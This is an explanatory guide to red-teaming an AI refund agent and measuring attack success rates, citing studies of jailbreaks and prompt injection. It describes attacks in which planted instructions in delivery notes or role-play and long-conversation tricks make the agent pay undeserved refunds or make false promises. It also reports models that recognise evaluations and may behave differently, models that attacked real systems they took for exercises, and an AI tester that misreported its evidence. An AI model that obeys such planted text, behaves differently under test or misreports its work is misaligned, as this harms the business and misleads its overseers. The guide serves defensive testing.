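A known attack suite is a stored collection of prompts that have worked against some AI system before. A program sends each prompt to the agent and records the result, so testers can prepare several hundred attempts and read the log in six hours ($900). Much of that time goes into choosing relevant attacks. Srivastava and colleagues point out, for example, that a banking chatbot's attack success rate can mislead if the attacks have nothing to do with banking. The retailer's testers drop the requests for weapon recipes, rewrite the rest around orders and refunds, and run them in English and Spanish. One old role-play trick fails in English but works in Spanish, and the agent promises a free replacement for life.

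A failure on a known attack is embarrassing and worth finding early, but a clean result is weaker evidence of security than it used to be. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that fixed prompt-injection attacks had stopped working on the leading models by mid-2025. Developers also check for old attacks themselves. OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra against the jailbreaks from earlier rounds before it ran new automated attacks. A retailer that rents a recent model from a leading developer should therefore expect to do well against a public list of attacks.

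Combining old jailbreak techniques can make them work again. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a release from a nonprofit research group, describes a test of 1,500 combinations, drawn from more than 60 published techniques, on each of four models. FAR.AI was looking for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one subject. The requests concerned weapons and hacking. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for either GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 after spending more than $14,200. The third of the combinations that experts had guided produced 385 of the 448 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5.

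### Probing by hand

The testers spend 18 hours ($2,700) writing emails themselves, more than on any other step. A person can read a refusal, guess the reason and change the story. People also notice harms that nobody listed, because they know what would upset a customer. Majumdar and colleagues cite evidence that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers, so the testers start with what a dishonest customer would try, such as denying that a parcel arrived.

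One tester then plays the former partner from the threat model, who still has an order number from when the couple lived together. The tester writes from an unknown address, poses as the customer and asks about a missing parcel. The agent looks up the customer's latest order and repeats the delivery address, which is the customer's new home. The attack exploits the excessive permission that the testers noticed while reading.

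At five minutes per email, testers can get through about 200 emails in 18 hours. They will probably miss a weakness that appears one time in a thousand, or one that only an odd wording triggers. They may also rely too much on tricks that worked on earlier jobs.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how long experts need to break a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Testers tried to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests in each. This took ten minutes for one system, using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours for the other, which required a new attack. By then, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

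The time needed to break a model also depends on the subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, reported five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. He also reported that models whose weights anyone can download were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

Later results suggest that experts could still get past a model's safeguards within hours in the first half of 2026. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that Davies's team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking query OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent.

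Developers work hardest on safeguards for subjects such as biological weapons, and AISI found much weaker protection elsewhere. The retailer's refunds are an ordinary business matter, so a skilled tester would probably need closer to ten minutes than seven hours to get an undeserved one.

*Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (January 2025) presents eight lessons from Microsoft's own testing. Srivastava and colleagues, summarising the lessons, report that automation lets a team cover more, that human oversight remains indispensable, and that red-teaming differs from benchmarking. The lesson on human oversight needs some updating, since by late 2026 automated attackers were succeeding where human competitors had nearly run out of new attacks.

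### Automated search

In an automated search, one AI model writes attacks on another model acting as an agent. A program sends each attack to the agent, scores what the agent did and keeps the attempts that came closest to succeeding. The attacking model studies these results, suggests why the others failed and writes a new version.

The retailer's testers spend 12 hours ($1,800) setting up the search and reading its results, and $300 on model fees. The search starts from a refund request that the agent rightly refused because the return period had ended. After 140 attempts, the agent pays. The successful email says the money corrects an accounting error, a case that the returns policy doesn't mention and neither tester had considered.

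An automated search can try far more wordings than a person can, but it optimizes only for the goal that the testers set. It will not reveal, for example, that customers find the agent's tone insulting. A fault in the scoring program can also make a failed attempt pass as successful, so a person has to read every attempt scored as a success.

The best-known evidence for this method comes from Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work and adjusted it to that defence. Most of the 12 then failed more than 90% of the time:

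- Two defences rearrange the prompt to stress what the user asked for. Stock attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, and adapted ones more than 95%.
- A model whose developers had trained it to resist injected instructions went from 2% to 96%.
- Three filters that try to recognise malicious text let through more than 90%. A fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%.

More than 500 people were also invited to attack some of the same defences. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively broke every scenario. A scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded, so a retailer with two testers should not expect to match that result.

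The attackers in this study had advantages that a refund fraudster lacks. Some could see a filter's confidence scores, and none had a limit on computing power. Nasr and colleagues also warn against comparing the 12 figures, because the tests differed.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave its attacker much less to work with. The attacker had a small number of attempts and could see only whether each one had worked, as a fraudster can when the money arrives. Against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped every stock attack, but adapted attacks succeeded 28% of the time. That is well below the other study's 71%, although the set-ups differed, but it is still far too high for a tool that pays out money.

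### Long conversations

Some attacks work only over several messages. Business Standard's *AI jailbreak* describes Crescendo, a technique that Microsoft identified in 2024. The attacker asks a series of harmless questions that gradually lead a model towards something it would normally refuse. Microsoft said the technique could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. In another technique, the attacker fills the conversation with invented examples of an assistant obeying harmful requests.

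Developers now train models to resist these methods. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer exchanges. But a model that resists attempts to extract hacking instructions may still lose track of what it told a customer days earlier.

The retailer's testers spend eight hours ($1,200) on about 30 long conversations. In one, a tester plays an honest but insistent customer. The agent writes early on that a parcel "should" arrive by Friday. The wording becomes a little more certain with each email, and by the fourteenth message the agent has guaranteed Friday delivery and offered compensation if the parcel is late. A stock suite or a filter that reads one message at a time would have missed the problem, because no single email looks like an attack. Thirty conversations are too few to estimate how often this happens.

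### Planted instructions

An attacker can also hide instructions in material that the agent reads during a task, such as a document, a web page or the result of a database lookup. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection or agent hijacking. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, it works because agents generally combine the developer's instructions and outside data into a single input, with no clear line between them.

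The retailer's testers spend 12 hours ($1,800) planting text in each of the places they listed on the first day. The delivery notes are the weak point. A tester places an order, types an instruction into the notes and later sends an innocent question about the parcel. The agent looks up the order, treats the note as an instruction from the retailer and refunds an item that nobody has returned. The method works well for known channels but misses any left off the first day's list.

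The results of a public competition in 2025 suggest why this step deserves so much time. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 AI models in 44 simulated workplaces, for prizes totalling $171,800. They succeeded more than 62,000 times, and every model failed on every type of forbidden behaviour. Planted instructions worked in 27.1% of sessions and direct messages in 5.7%. For forbidden actions, such as making an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%.

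*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a later competition devoted to planted instructions. Its 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are per attempt, whereas the 2025 figure of 27.1% is per session, and a participant could try several times in a session. The overall rate per attempt was about 3.4% in 2025 and 3.2% in the later event, so the two competitions do not show clear progress.

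By autumn 2026, Kurakin and colleagues had reported that attacks from one competition platform worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

Testers can gain a lot by writing new attacks, as the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), showed in January 2025. It tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public test environment with simulated office, travel, chat and banking tools. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. The team and colleagues from the UK institute then wrote new attacks using some of the office tasks, and the best one worked 81% of the time on tasks they had held back. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments.

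The team then repeated each attack 25 times on five harmful tasks, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Success rates and harm varied widely across the tasks, so the average was a poor guide to any one of them. The model tested is now two years old and its percentages don't apply to current agents, but later studies support the advice to write new attacks and repeat them.

*INFUSE* (2026), which tested 19 models over 41,824 runs, found that safety filters built for chatbots transfer poorly to instructions hidden in an agent's surroundings. Strengthening the agent's own instructions worked better, though on some models it made the agent less useful. More capable models were not necessarily safer.

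How often attacks succeed also depends on the agent's task. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed much more often when the user tells the agent to do whatever a message asks instead of naming a particular action. The refund agent's standing task is to deal with each email as it arrives, which is close to that worst case.

### What these studies imply for one product

An attacker who adapts may quickly get past a system that has survived a fixed list of attacks. The evidence does not show that such an attacker always will, so surviving the list may still mean something. The average effect of adapting can be modest. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) took the highest attack success rate against each of several defences and averaged them. On one small model, the average rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive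 ones. On another, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

Some defences also withstand attack. Ma and colleagues examined five that had stopped nearly all the stock attacks, and adapted attacks got past every one except Progent. They found that defences that restrict what an agent may do protect more reliably than those that try to recognise hostile text. This supports the retailer's decision to enforce its refund limit in the payment software.

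How well a system withstands attack also depends on the attacker. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an attacker from 16 AI agents in eight teams, which shared notes and had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. The attacker tried to make the target perform a harmless action its user had not requested.

When Gemini 4 Argon attacked another copy of itself, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% with the full budget. The older Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted the strongest attacker in only 1% of scenarios. Three weaker Gemini models made hardly any progress against Argon in 150 attempts, so a company that had tested Argon with one of them would have reported an almost perfect result. The retailer's report should therefore name the attacking model and the number of attempts beside any claim that the agent survived.

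DeepMind had switched off the protections that normally surround Gemini. A harmless goal may also arouse less suspicion than a demand for money. In a smaller test on Gemini 3.6 Flash with those protections on, the swarm broke 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. That test used a different attacking model, different scenarios and far fewer attempts, so the gap between the two results does not measure what the protections contributed.

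A competition's success rate is an even poorer estimate of the risk to one product. Prizes attract skilled, persistent attackers, while most of the retailer's customers only want to track a parcel. Organisers also choose scenarios with something worth stealing, whereas the refund agent can lose at most $200 on an order if its limit works. Sending 150 emails about one order might raise suspicion, although a fraudster with dozens of accounts could spread them out. But a competition's simulated tools may be tidier than the retailer's real ones, so the risk to a product can also be higher than the published rate suggests.

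Competitions are more useful for deciding what to test. Their results point the retailer towards planted instructions and help it choose attacks. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on less robust ones, but not the reverse. A tester who can run only a few attacks should choose ones that beat the most robust models.

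### Testing the surrounding software

*Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) divides the search for vulnerabilities into code scanning, tests of the running application, penetration testing and AI red-teaming. Code scanning reads a program without running it and can find passwords that a developer left in the files. Tests of the running application show whether an attacker can reach a fault or bypass a login. Penetration testing combines small faults into one serious attack. A team that skips one of these parts will miss the faults that only that part can find.

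The retailer's testers have eight hours ($1,200), so they test only the connections between the agent and the software for orders, payments and email. They send two emails at the same moment, each asking for a legitimate $150 refund on the same order, and two copies of the agent handle them. The payment software checks each request against the $200 limit before it has recorded the other, so it pays both, $300 in total. The fault is in the payment software, and the testers could not have isolated it by prompting the agent. A full penetration test would take much longer, so the report lists the rest of the retailer's software as untested.

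AI is making this work cheaper. In December 2026, AISI published a test in which OpenAI models tried to take over a simulated company network that security specialists had hardened. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, taking a median of 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded every time, but took 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

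The retailer cannot assume it could buy the same test for $168. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the institute had disabled the models' safeguards, which remain on in the public versions. The network was also small, with no staff watching for intruders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

Noumi and colleagues argue that prompt instructions do not block the commands a model tries to run, so anyone who uses an AI attacker also has to confine it with separate software.

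### Writing up the findings

A finding is useful only if somebody else can make it happen again. One tester writes down the steps, and the other follows them from a clean start without asking for help. If the second attempt fails, the tester repeats it several times, since the agent's replies vary, and records every result. The invented finding about delivery notes looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
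|---|---|
| Weakness | The agent obeys instructions in an order's delivery notes |
| Goal and severity | Unauthorised refund; critical |
| Version | Named model version, instructions, filters and tools, as in the test plan |
| Starting point | One delivered order for $120; no return |
| Steps | Customer types an instruction into the notes at checkout, then asks an ordinary question about the parcel; exact wording in the restricted file |
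| Expected result | The agent answers the question and ignores the instruction |
| Actual result | The payment software records a $120 refund; log entry attached |
| Reproduced by | The second tester, from the written steps alone |
| Likely cause | The order lookup returns customers' text without marking it as untrusted |
| Not tested | Gift messages, which the lookup also returns |

The likely cause deserves its own line because several findings can share the same cause. The disclosure to the former partner and the excessive permission both come from an order lookup that does not check who is asking. If the report listed them as unrelated faults, an engineer might make the agent more cautious with unknown senders without fixing the lookup.

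AI can draft these records, but a tester needs to compare every line with the logs. Noumi and colleagues describe how their AI testing system wrote a report that contradicted its earlier evidence and confidently described files the system had never opened. The system had run out of context, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. They estimate that a model with room for 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) would start losing its earliest evidence in fewer than seven stages of such a test. They recommend storing the evidence in files and giving the model that plans the test only short summaries.

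The testers use the last six exploratory hours ($900) to choose the 60 scenarios for the counted attempts. They include the attacks that worked and some that nearly did, varying the goods, amounts and stories. They leave out the double refund because it depends on timing rather than persuasion, and an engineer can confirm it by sending two requests directly to the payment software.

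## Measuring what the attacks show

In three days of counted attempts, the invented retailer's testers made 600 attacks on the customer-service agent, and 24 worked, an attack success rate of 4%. Whether that is a good result depends on who attacked, how often they could try, what counted as success and who judged the outcome.

### What an attack success rate measures

Published attack success rates for a single model can differ more than a hundredfold. In the prompt-injection competition that He and Zharmagambetov describe, 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, in which a single strong attack worked 4.7% of the time and an attacker with 100 attempts got through 63% of the time. Anthropic tested the model as a browser agent, also with 100 attempts per environment,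 but counted every attack separately. The success rate was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. All five figures can be correct because they differ in the test used, the safeguards in place, or how success was counted.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat a success rate as an estimate of the chance that an attack succeeds under a stated threat model, much as the survival rate in a drug trial estimates survival among patients outside the trial. Their threat model specifies what counts as success, the range of goals that attackers pursue, and conditions such as the attackers' resources and knowledge. Two rates are worth comparing only if they estimate comparable quantities and the measurements are accurate.

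One of their examples of a flawed comparison is a 2023 study of two ways to jailbreak Llama 2 13B-Chat. The study's own method, which varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, succeeded on 89% of requests. The rival method, which adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt, succeeded on 31%. But the study sampled 392 responses per request for its own method, eight at each of 49 settings, and counted a success if the most promising one was harmful. It sampled only one response per request for the rival. A request with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time, so these scores don't establish which method is stronger.

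Chouldechova and colleagues then sent Llama 2 7B harmful requests without jailbreaks, 50 times each at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, the grader classified at least one answer as harmful. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model with about as many tries. The studies used different graders, but repetition alone seems to explain much of the jailbreaks' success.

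A test can also include requests that a model may properly grant. That earlier study's 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model can answer without breaking any reasonable policy. The invented retailer's test would have the same flaw if one of its customers were entitled to a refund.

The retailer should therefore never write "4%" alone. It can write that two testers ran 60 scenarios ten times each against a named version of the system, and that 24 of the 600 attempts achieved one of three defined goals. The figure does not estimate how often ordinary customers would succeed, because the testers included scenarios that had already worked.

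### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose that none of the 600 attempts had succeeded. The agent could still have a weakness, but not one that appears often. To find out how often, let *p* be the true chance that one attempt succeeds, and assume that the attempts are independent and all have the same chance. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher the true rate, the more surprising a clean run becomes. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

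(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 600 attempts without a success, the limit is 0.5%, or 1 in 200. Any higher rate would have produced at least one success in more than 95% of such tests, but this does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being lower. If the retailer's agent answered 50,000 emails a year and all of them were like the test emails, a rate at the limit would mean about 250 failures a year.

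Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same arithmetic to calculate what a test can establish before anyone runs it. The method takes a given failure rate and calculates how much more likely a clean result would be if the true rate were half that. With 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times likelier at a failure rate of 0.5% than at 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. It is only 1.3 times likelier at 0.05% than at 0.1%, which is very weak evidence. Kaur calls the strongest evidence a test can produce within its budget the "evidential ceiling".

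To keep the chance of a misleading clean result below 5%, a tester needs 299 attempts if the true rate is 1 in 100, and 2,995 if it is 1 in 1,000. Kaur compares these numbers with the sizes of three well-known public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench (520 prompts), HarmBench (400) and StrongREJECT (313). All three are large enough for a rate of 1 in 100 but far too small for 1 in 1,000. The table applies the same formulas to these sets and to the invented retailer's test.

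| Clean attempts | Where the number comes from | 95% upper limit | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1 in 100 | Chance if it is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One scenario in the retailer's test | 26% | 90% | 99% |
| 200 | One attack goal in the retailer's test | 1.5% | 13% | 82% |
| 313 | StrongREJECT | 0.95% | 4% | 73% |
| 400 | HarmBench | 0.75% | 2% | 67% |
| 520 | AdvBench | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59% |
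| 600 | The retailer's whole test | 0.50% | 0.2% | 55% |
| 2,995 | Kaur's requirement for 1 in 1,000 | 0.10% | Almost zero | 5% |

Showing that one model is safer than another takes far more prompts. A tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench, the tester would detect that drop about 23% of the time, and with HarmBench about 19%.

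Kaur concludes that no feasible test of this kind is large enough for very rare failures. Kaur sets the practical maximum at 100,000 attempts and requires only that a clean result double the odds in favour of the lower rate. Even that standard cannot be met for failures rarer than about 1 in 72,000. A different budget or standard would move this boundary, and Kaur does not claim that any particular harm is that rare, because nobody has measured the rates well. But a company worried about a failure that rare needs another kind of evidence. For example, engineers can inspect the payment software that enforces the retailer's $200 limit, although the double refund showed that such software needs testing too.

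The boundary applies to large sets of independent prompts, and a skilled campaign can provide evidence with much less testing. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign finds nothing, the evidence is as strong as about 4,400 clean prompts would provide for failures at 1 in 1,000. If a campaign is equally likely to break safe and unsafe systems, its failure provides no evidence. Few companies know either percentage for their testers. The retailer could at least ask its testers to attack a copy of the agent with the refund rules deliberately weakened. If they cannot break that copy, their failure to break the real agent is weak evidence that it is safe.

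Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, that the formula for zero failures dates from 1983 and that the failure rates are assumptions. The calculation also does not measure whether the prompts resemble real use. When Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries to chatbots, the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Real attackers' messages might be closer to the benchmarks, but no large public collection of them exists.

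### Attempts that share a scenario

The upper limit assumes that the attempts are independent, but the retailer's are not. If the agent sees through the empty-box story once, it will probably do so in most of the other nine runs. In the extreme case, where all ten runs of a scenario end the same way, the 600 clean attempts count as only 60, and the upper limit rises from 0.5% to 4.9%.

The retailer's observed count (also invented) shows the same clustering. The 24 successes came from nine scenarios, which succeeded 6, 5, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 times out of ten, while the other 51 never succeeded. The success rate is 4% per attempt (24 of 600) and 15% per scenario (9 of 60). The first figure is the average chance that one email of this kind works. The second is the share of scenarios that worked at least once in ten attempts, and it is more useful to the engineers, who have nine scenarios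 to investigate. A report should give both, because a company that wants to look safe will prefer to quote 4% and a firm that sells filters will prefer 15%.

Clustering also widens the margin of error. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a percentage, gives 2.7% to 5.9% for 24 successes in 600 independent attempts. *Cortex* (Dinu and Zeba, 2026), a paper on controls for coding agents, adds a second calculation that keeps the attempts on each scenario together. A program draws 60 scenarios at random from the 60 tested, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rate. It does this 1,000 times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. For the retailer, that range is roughly 1% to 7%. It is valid for other attacks only if the tested scenarios are typical of them, and the testers did not choose the scenarios at random.

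A rougher correction, which Kaur takes from survey statistics, divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of attempts per scenario and ρ (rho) measures how strongly their outcomes agree, from 0 for independent attempts to 1 for identical ones. With ten attempts per scenario and a ρ of only 0.1, 600 attempts give about as much information as 316 independent ones. The retailer's successes cluster more than that, and its attempts are equivalent to about 170 independent ones.

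Developers can obscure this problem by leaving out how they counted. In Kaur's example, Anthropic reported four harmful results among 328 prompts for Claude 2, one of its early models. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but it counted prompts rather than responses. Readers therefore cannot work out the rate of harmful responses, which is what a user would experience.

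The attempts in an adaptive search are extremely dependent, because the attacker builds each one on those before it. Kaur, like Dinu and Zeba, counts the whole search as one trial. The retailer's automated search, which extracted a refund on its 140th attempt, therefore counts as one successful trial. Reporting it as a success rate of 1 in 140 would make the agent look much safer than it is.

### Persistent attackers

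An attacker who keeps trying can have a large chance of succeeding at least once, even if the chance per attempt is small. If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A fraudster with 50 accounts could make 100 attempts by sending two emails from each.

Measured rates usually climb more slowly than this formula predicts, because scenarios vary in difficulty. Attacks succeed early in the easy ones, and repeated attempts help only a little in those that are nearly immune. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for this by letting the chance of success vary between harmful requests when it estimates the risk over many attempts.

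Results for Anthropic's models show how large the difference can be. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives rates for one attempt and for 15. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the attack worked 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. The last column below shows what the single-attempt rate would imply if attempts were independent.

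| System | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 5, prompt-injection benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| Invented retailer's agent | 4% | 5 | 11% | 18% |
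| Invented retailer's agent | 4% | 10 | 15% | 34% |

The retailer can calculate its own figures from the runs it already has, using Dinu and Zeba's formula. If a scenario succeeded in three of its ten runs, five of those runs picked at random have a 92% chance of including at least one success. Averaging the five-run chance over all 60 scenarios gives 11%. The formula cannot go beyond ten attempts, because the retailer ran each scenario only ten times. To learn what 100 attempts would achieve, the testers would have to run a few scenarios 100 times.

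An average also hides the scenario that worked six times in ten, so the retailer still applies its acceptance criteria to each weakness separately.

### Errors by the grader

A grader is the person or program that judges whether an attack attempt succeeded. The retailer's testers read all 600 conversations, which took 40 hours, and found that 24 attacks had worked. To see whether a program could do the grading next time, they had a language model grade the same conversations. It caught 90% of the successful attacks and wrongly flagged 5% of the failed attempts.

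On average, this grader flags 21.6 of the 24 real successes and 28.8 of the 576 failed attempts. Only about 22 of the roughly 50 flags are real, and the reported success rate is 8.4% when the true rate is 4%. A 5% false positive rate inflates the result this much because there are 24 failed attempts for every success.

False flags distort the result more when the retailer counts scenarios. A scenario in which the attack never succeeded has a 40% chance of at least one false flag in ten runs, so about 20 of the 51 clean scenarios will look broken. With the 9 that really are broken, the retailer would count about 29 of the 60 scenarios as broken, which is nearly half instead of 15%.

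Few published graders do better than this invented one. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated graders with human judgments of chatbot responses. The best, JADES, wrongly flagged 5.8% of failed attacks in one set of responses. In the other set, it wrongly flagged 3.9%, and its scores imply that it caught about 92% of the successes. Another grader matched the human judgments 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the responses it flagged were real successes. These graders were tested on English answers to harmful requests, so the retailer would need to check its own grader on refund emails in English and Spanish.

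Crude graders can reverse a result. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested attacks that translate a harmful request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. A grader that looked only for refusal phrases gave these attacks a success rate of 96.0%. A language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing gave them 2.7%. Of 50 responses the researchers read from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English. The models in this study were small, but the grading error does not depend on model size. The first grader would also count an attack on a refund agent as successful if the agent only summarized the customer's email and paid nothing.

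*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) proposes a grading method that avoids false alarms even if it misses some successful jailbreaks. This may suit a benchmark, since false alarms inflate published rates. A company looking for weaknesses before an audit should instead accept more false alarms to catch more successful jailbreaks, because a false alarm adds four minutes of reading, while a missed jailbreak may reach customers.

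Comparing two systems requires a grader with the same error rates on both. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the reported attack success rate is, on average, the true rate times the share of successes the grader catches, plus the share of attempts that fail times the grader's false-alarm rate. In their example, attacks succeed 50% of the time against each of two systems, and the grader judges 80% of each system's responses correctly. But it misses more successes on one system and raises more false alarms on the other, so the reported rates are 46% and 60%. If the retailer switches to a model that writes longer replies, the grader may start making different errors, and the reported success rate against the agent could change even if the true rate does not.

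Anyone who knows a grader's error rates can reverse the formula. The retailer subtracts the 5% false-alarm rate from the reported 8.4% and divides by 85%, the difference between 90% and 5%, which gives the true 4%. But if the grader's false-alarm rate on these emails were really 7%, the reported rate would be 10.3%, and the same correction would give 6.3%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used a simpler correction, multiplying each attack's success rate by the share of the grader's flags that were real. In one comparison, this made the attack with the highest reported rate the weakest. That attack generated many versions of each request and counted any single flag as a success, which gave the grader many chances to make a mistake.

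Adding a second grader that checks only the flagged attempts adds little work. Noumi and colleagues calculate that if 5% of attacks really succeed, 14% of a typical pattern-matching grader's flags are correct, and a stricter second grader raises this to 57%. Their second grader catches 85% of real successes and wrongly flags 10% of failed attacks. Applied to the retailer's 50 flags, it would leave about 21, of which 18 would be real. The gain depends on the two graders making different mistakes. Noumi and colleagues describe two prompts to the same underlying model as "one detector with extra latency". The second grader also discards some real successes, so the pair would miss about six of the 24 real successes.

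A person could check the grader's flags by reading all 50 flagged conversations in a little over three hours. Finding the successful attacks it missed is harder, because only two or three of the roughly 550 unflagged conversations would be real successes, and a random sample of 100 would probably contain none of them. For the two critical goals, the retailer should therefore rely on the payment log and the search for the fictitious customer's name, not on a language model. The grader is most useful for false promises, which require interpreting the wording.

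Some attempts have no outcome to grade, for example because the model's supplier blocked the reply or the connection failed halfway. Noumi and colleagues found that testing tools often record these as failed attacks. They expect this to hide serious weaknesses, because blocked or interrupted replies are more likely than most to come from attacks that were working. If 30 of the retailer's attempts had ended this way, the report should give a result for 570 attempts and list the other 30 as ungraded.

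### Reporting only the best run

A company can also mislead with accurate measurements if it makes several and publishes only the best. Chatbot Arena is a public site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large developers could test many private versions there and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Every score contains some luck, so the highest of 27 probably overstates the model's quality. The site's operators disputed the study.

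Chatbot Arena measures how much people like a model's answers, but owners can also pick the best of several private results on attack tests. Suppose attacks on an agent succeed 4% of the time, and its owner runs ten private tests of 100 independent attempts each. There is about a 60% chance that at least one test shows a success rate of 1% or less. The owner could then show an auditor a genuine log with one success in 100 attempts.

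Other choices have the same effect if the company makes them after seeing the results. Nguyen and colleagues' three graders scored the translation attacks at 96.0%, 62.7% and 2.7%, so a company that chose its grader after seeing the scores could report a very different result. The number of attempts matters too. On one model, a method that rewrites the prompt beat a method based on a fictional story by 64% to 32%. When the researchers limited both to five responses per request, the story method led by 66% to 16%. That change also cut the rewriting method from five parallel searches to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

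Kaur recommends that, before testing, developers publish the harms they will test for, the rates they want to detect and their decision criteria. The invented retailer has no reason to publish its plan, but it has signed one that names the version, scenarios and number of attempts. The plan should also name the grader and include a rule for discarding runs. If the order database fails and spoils a run, the testers should record the reason before anyone looks at the results. The report should list every run, including the discarded ones.

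### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects a test may behave differently than it does with customers. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned the possibility of being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did. In its June report on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it also wrote that the two models recognised evaluations, and reasoned about being graded, at significant rates. These findings make it harder to rule out that the models resisted attacks only because they had noticed a test, though they do not show that this happened.

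A model that suspects it is being tested can distort the result in either direction. If it becomes more careful, it will look safer than it is. It may also become less careful. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, models attacked real companies' systems because they treated those systems as part of an exercise. A refund agent that concludes it is handling practice money might likewise pay out more freely than it would in production.

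Running more attempts does not solve this problem. Kaur argues that if a model settles on one way of behaving as soon as it infers that it is being tested, every later result depends on that single inference. Six hundred clean attempts would then show how the model behaves in tests, but evaluators could not calculate from them how it behaves elsewhere.

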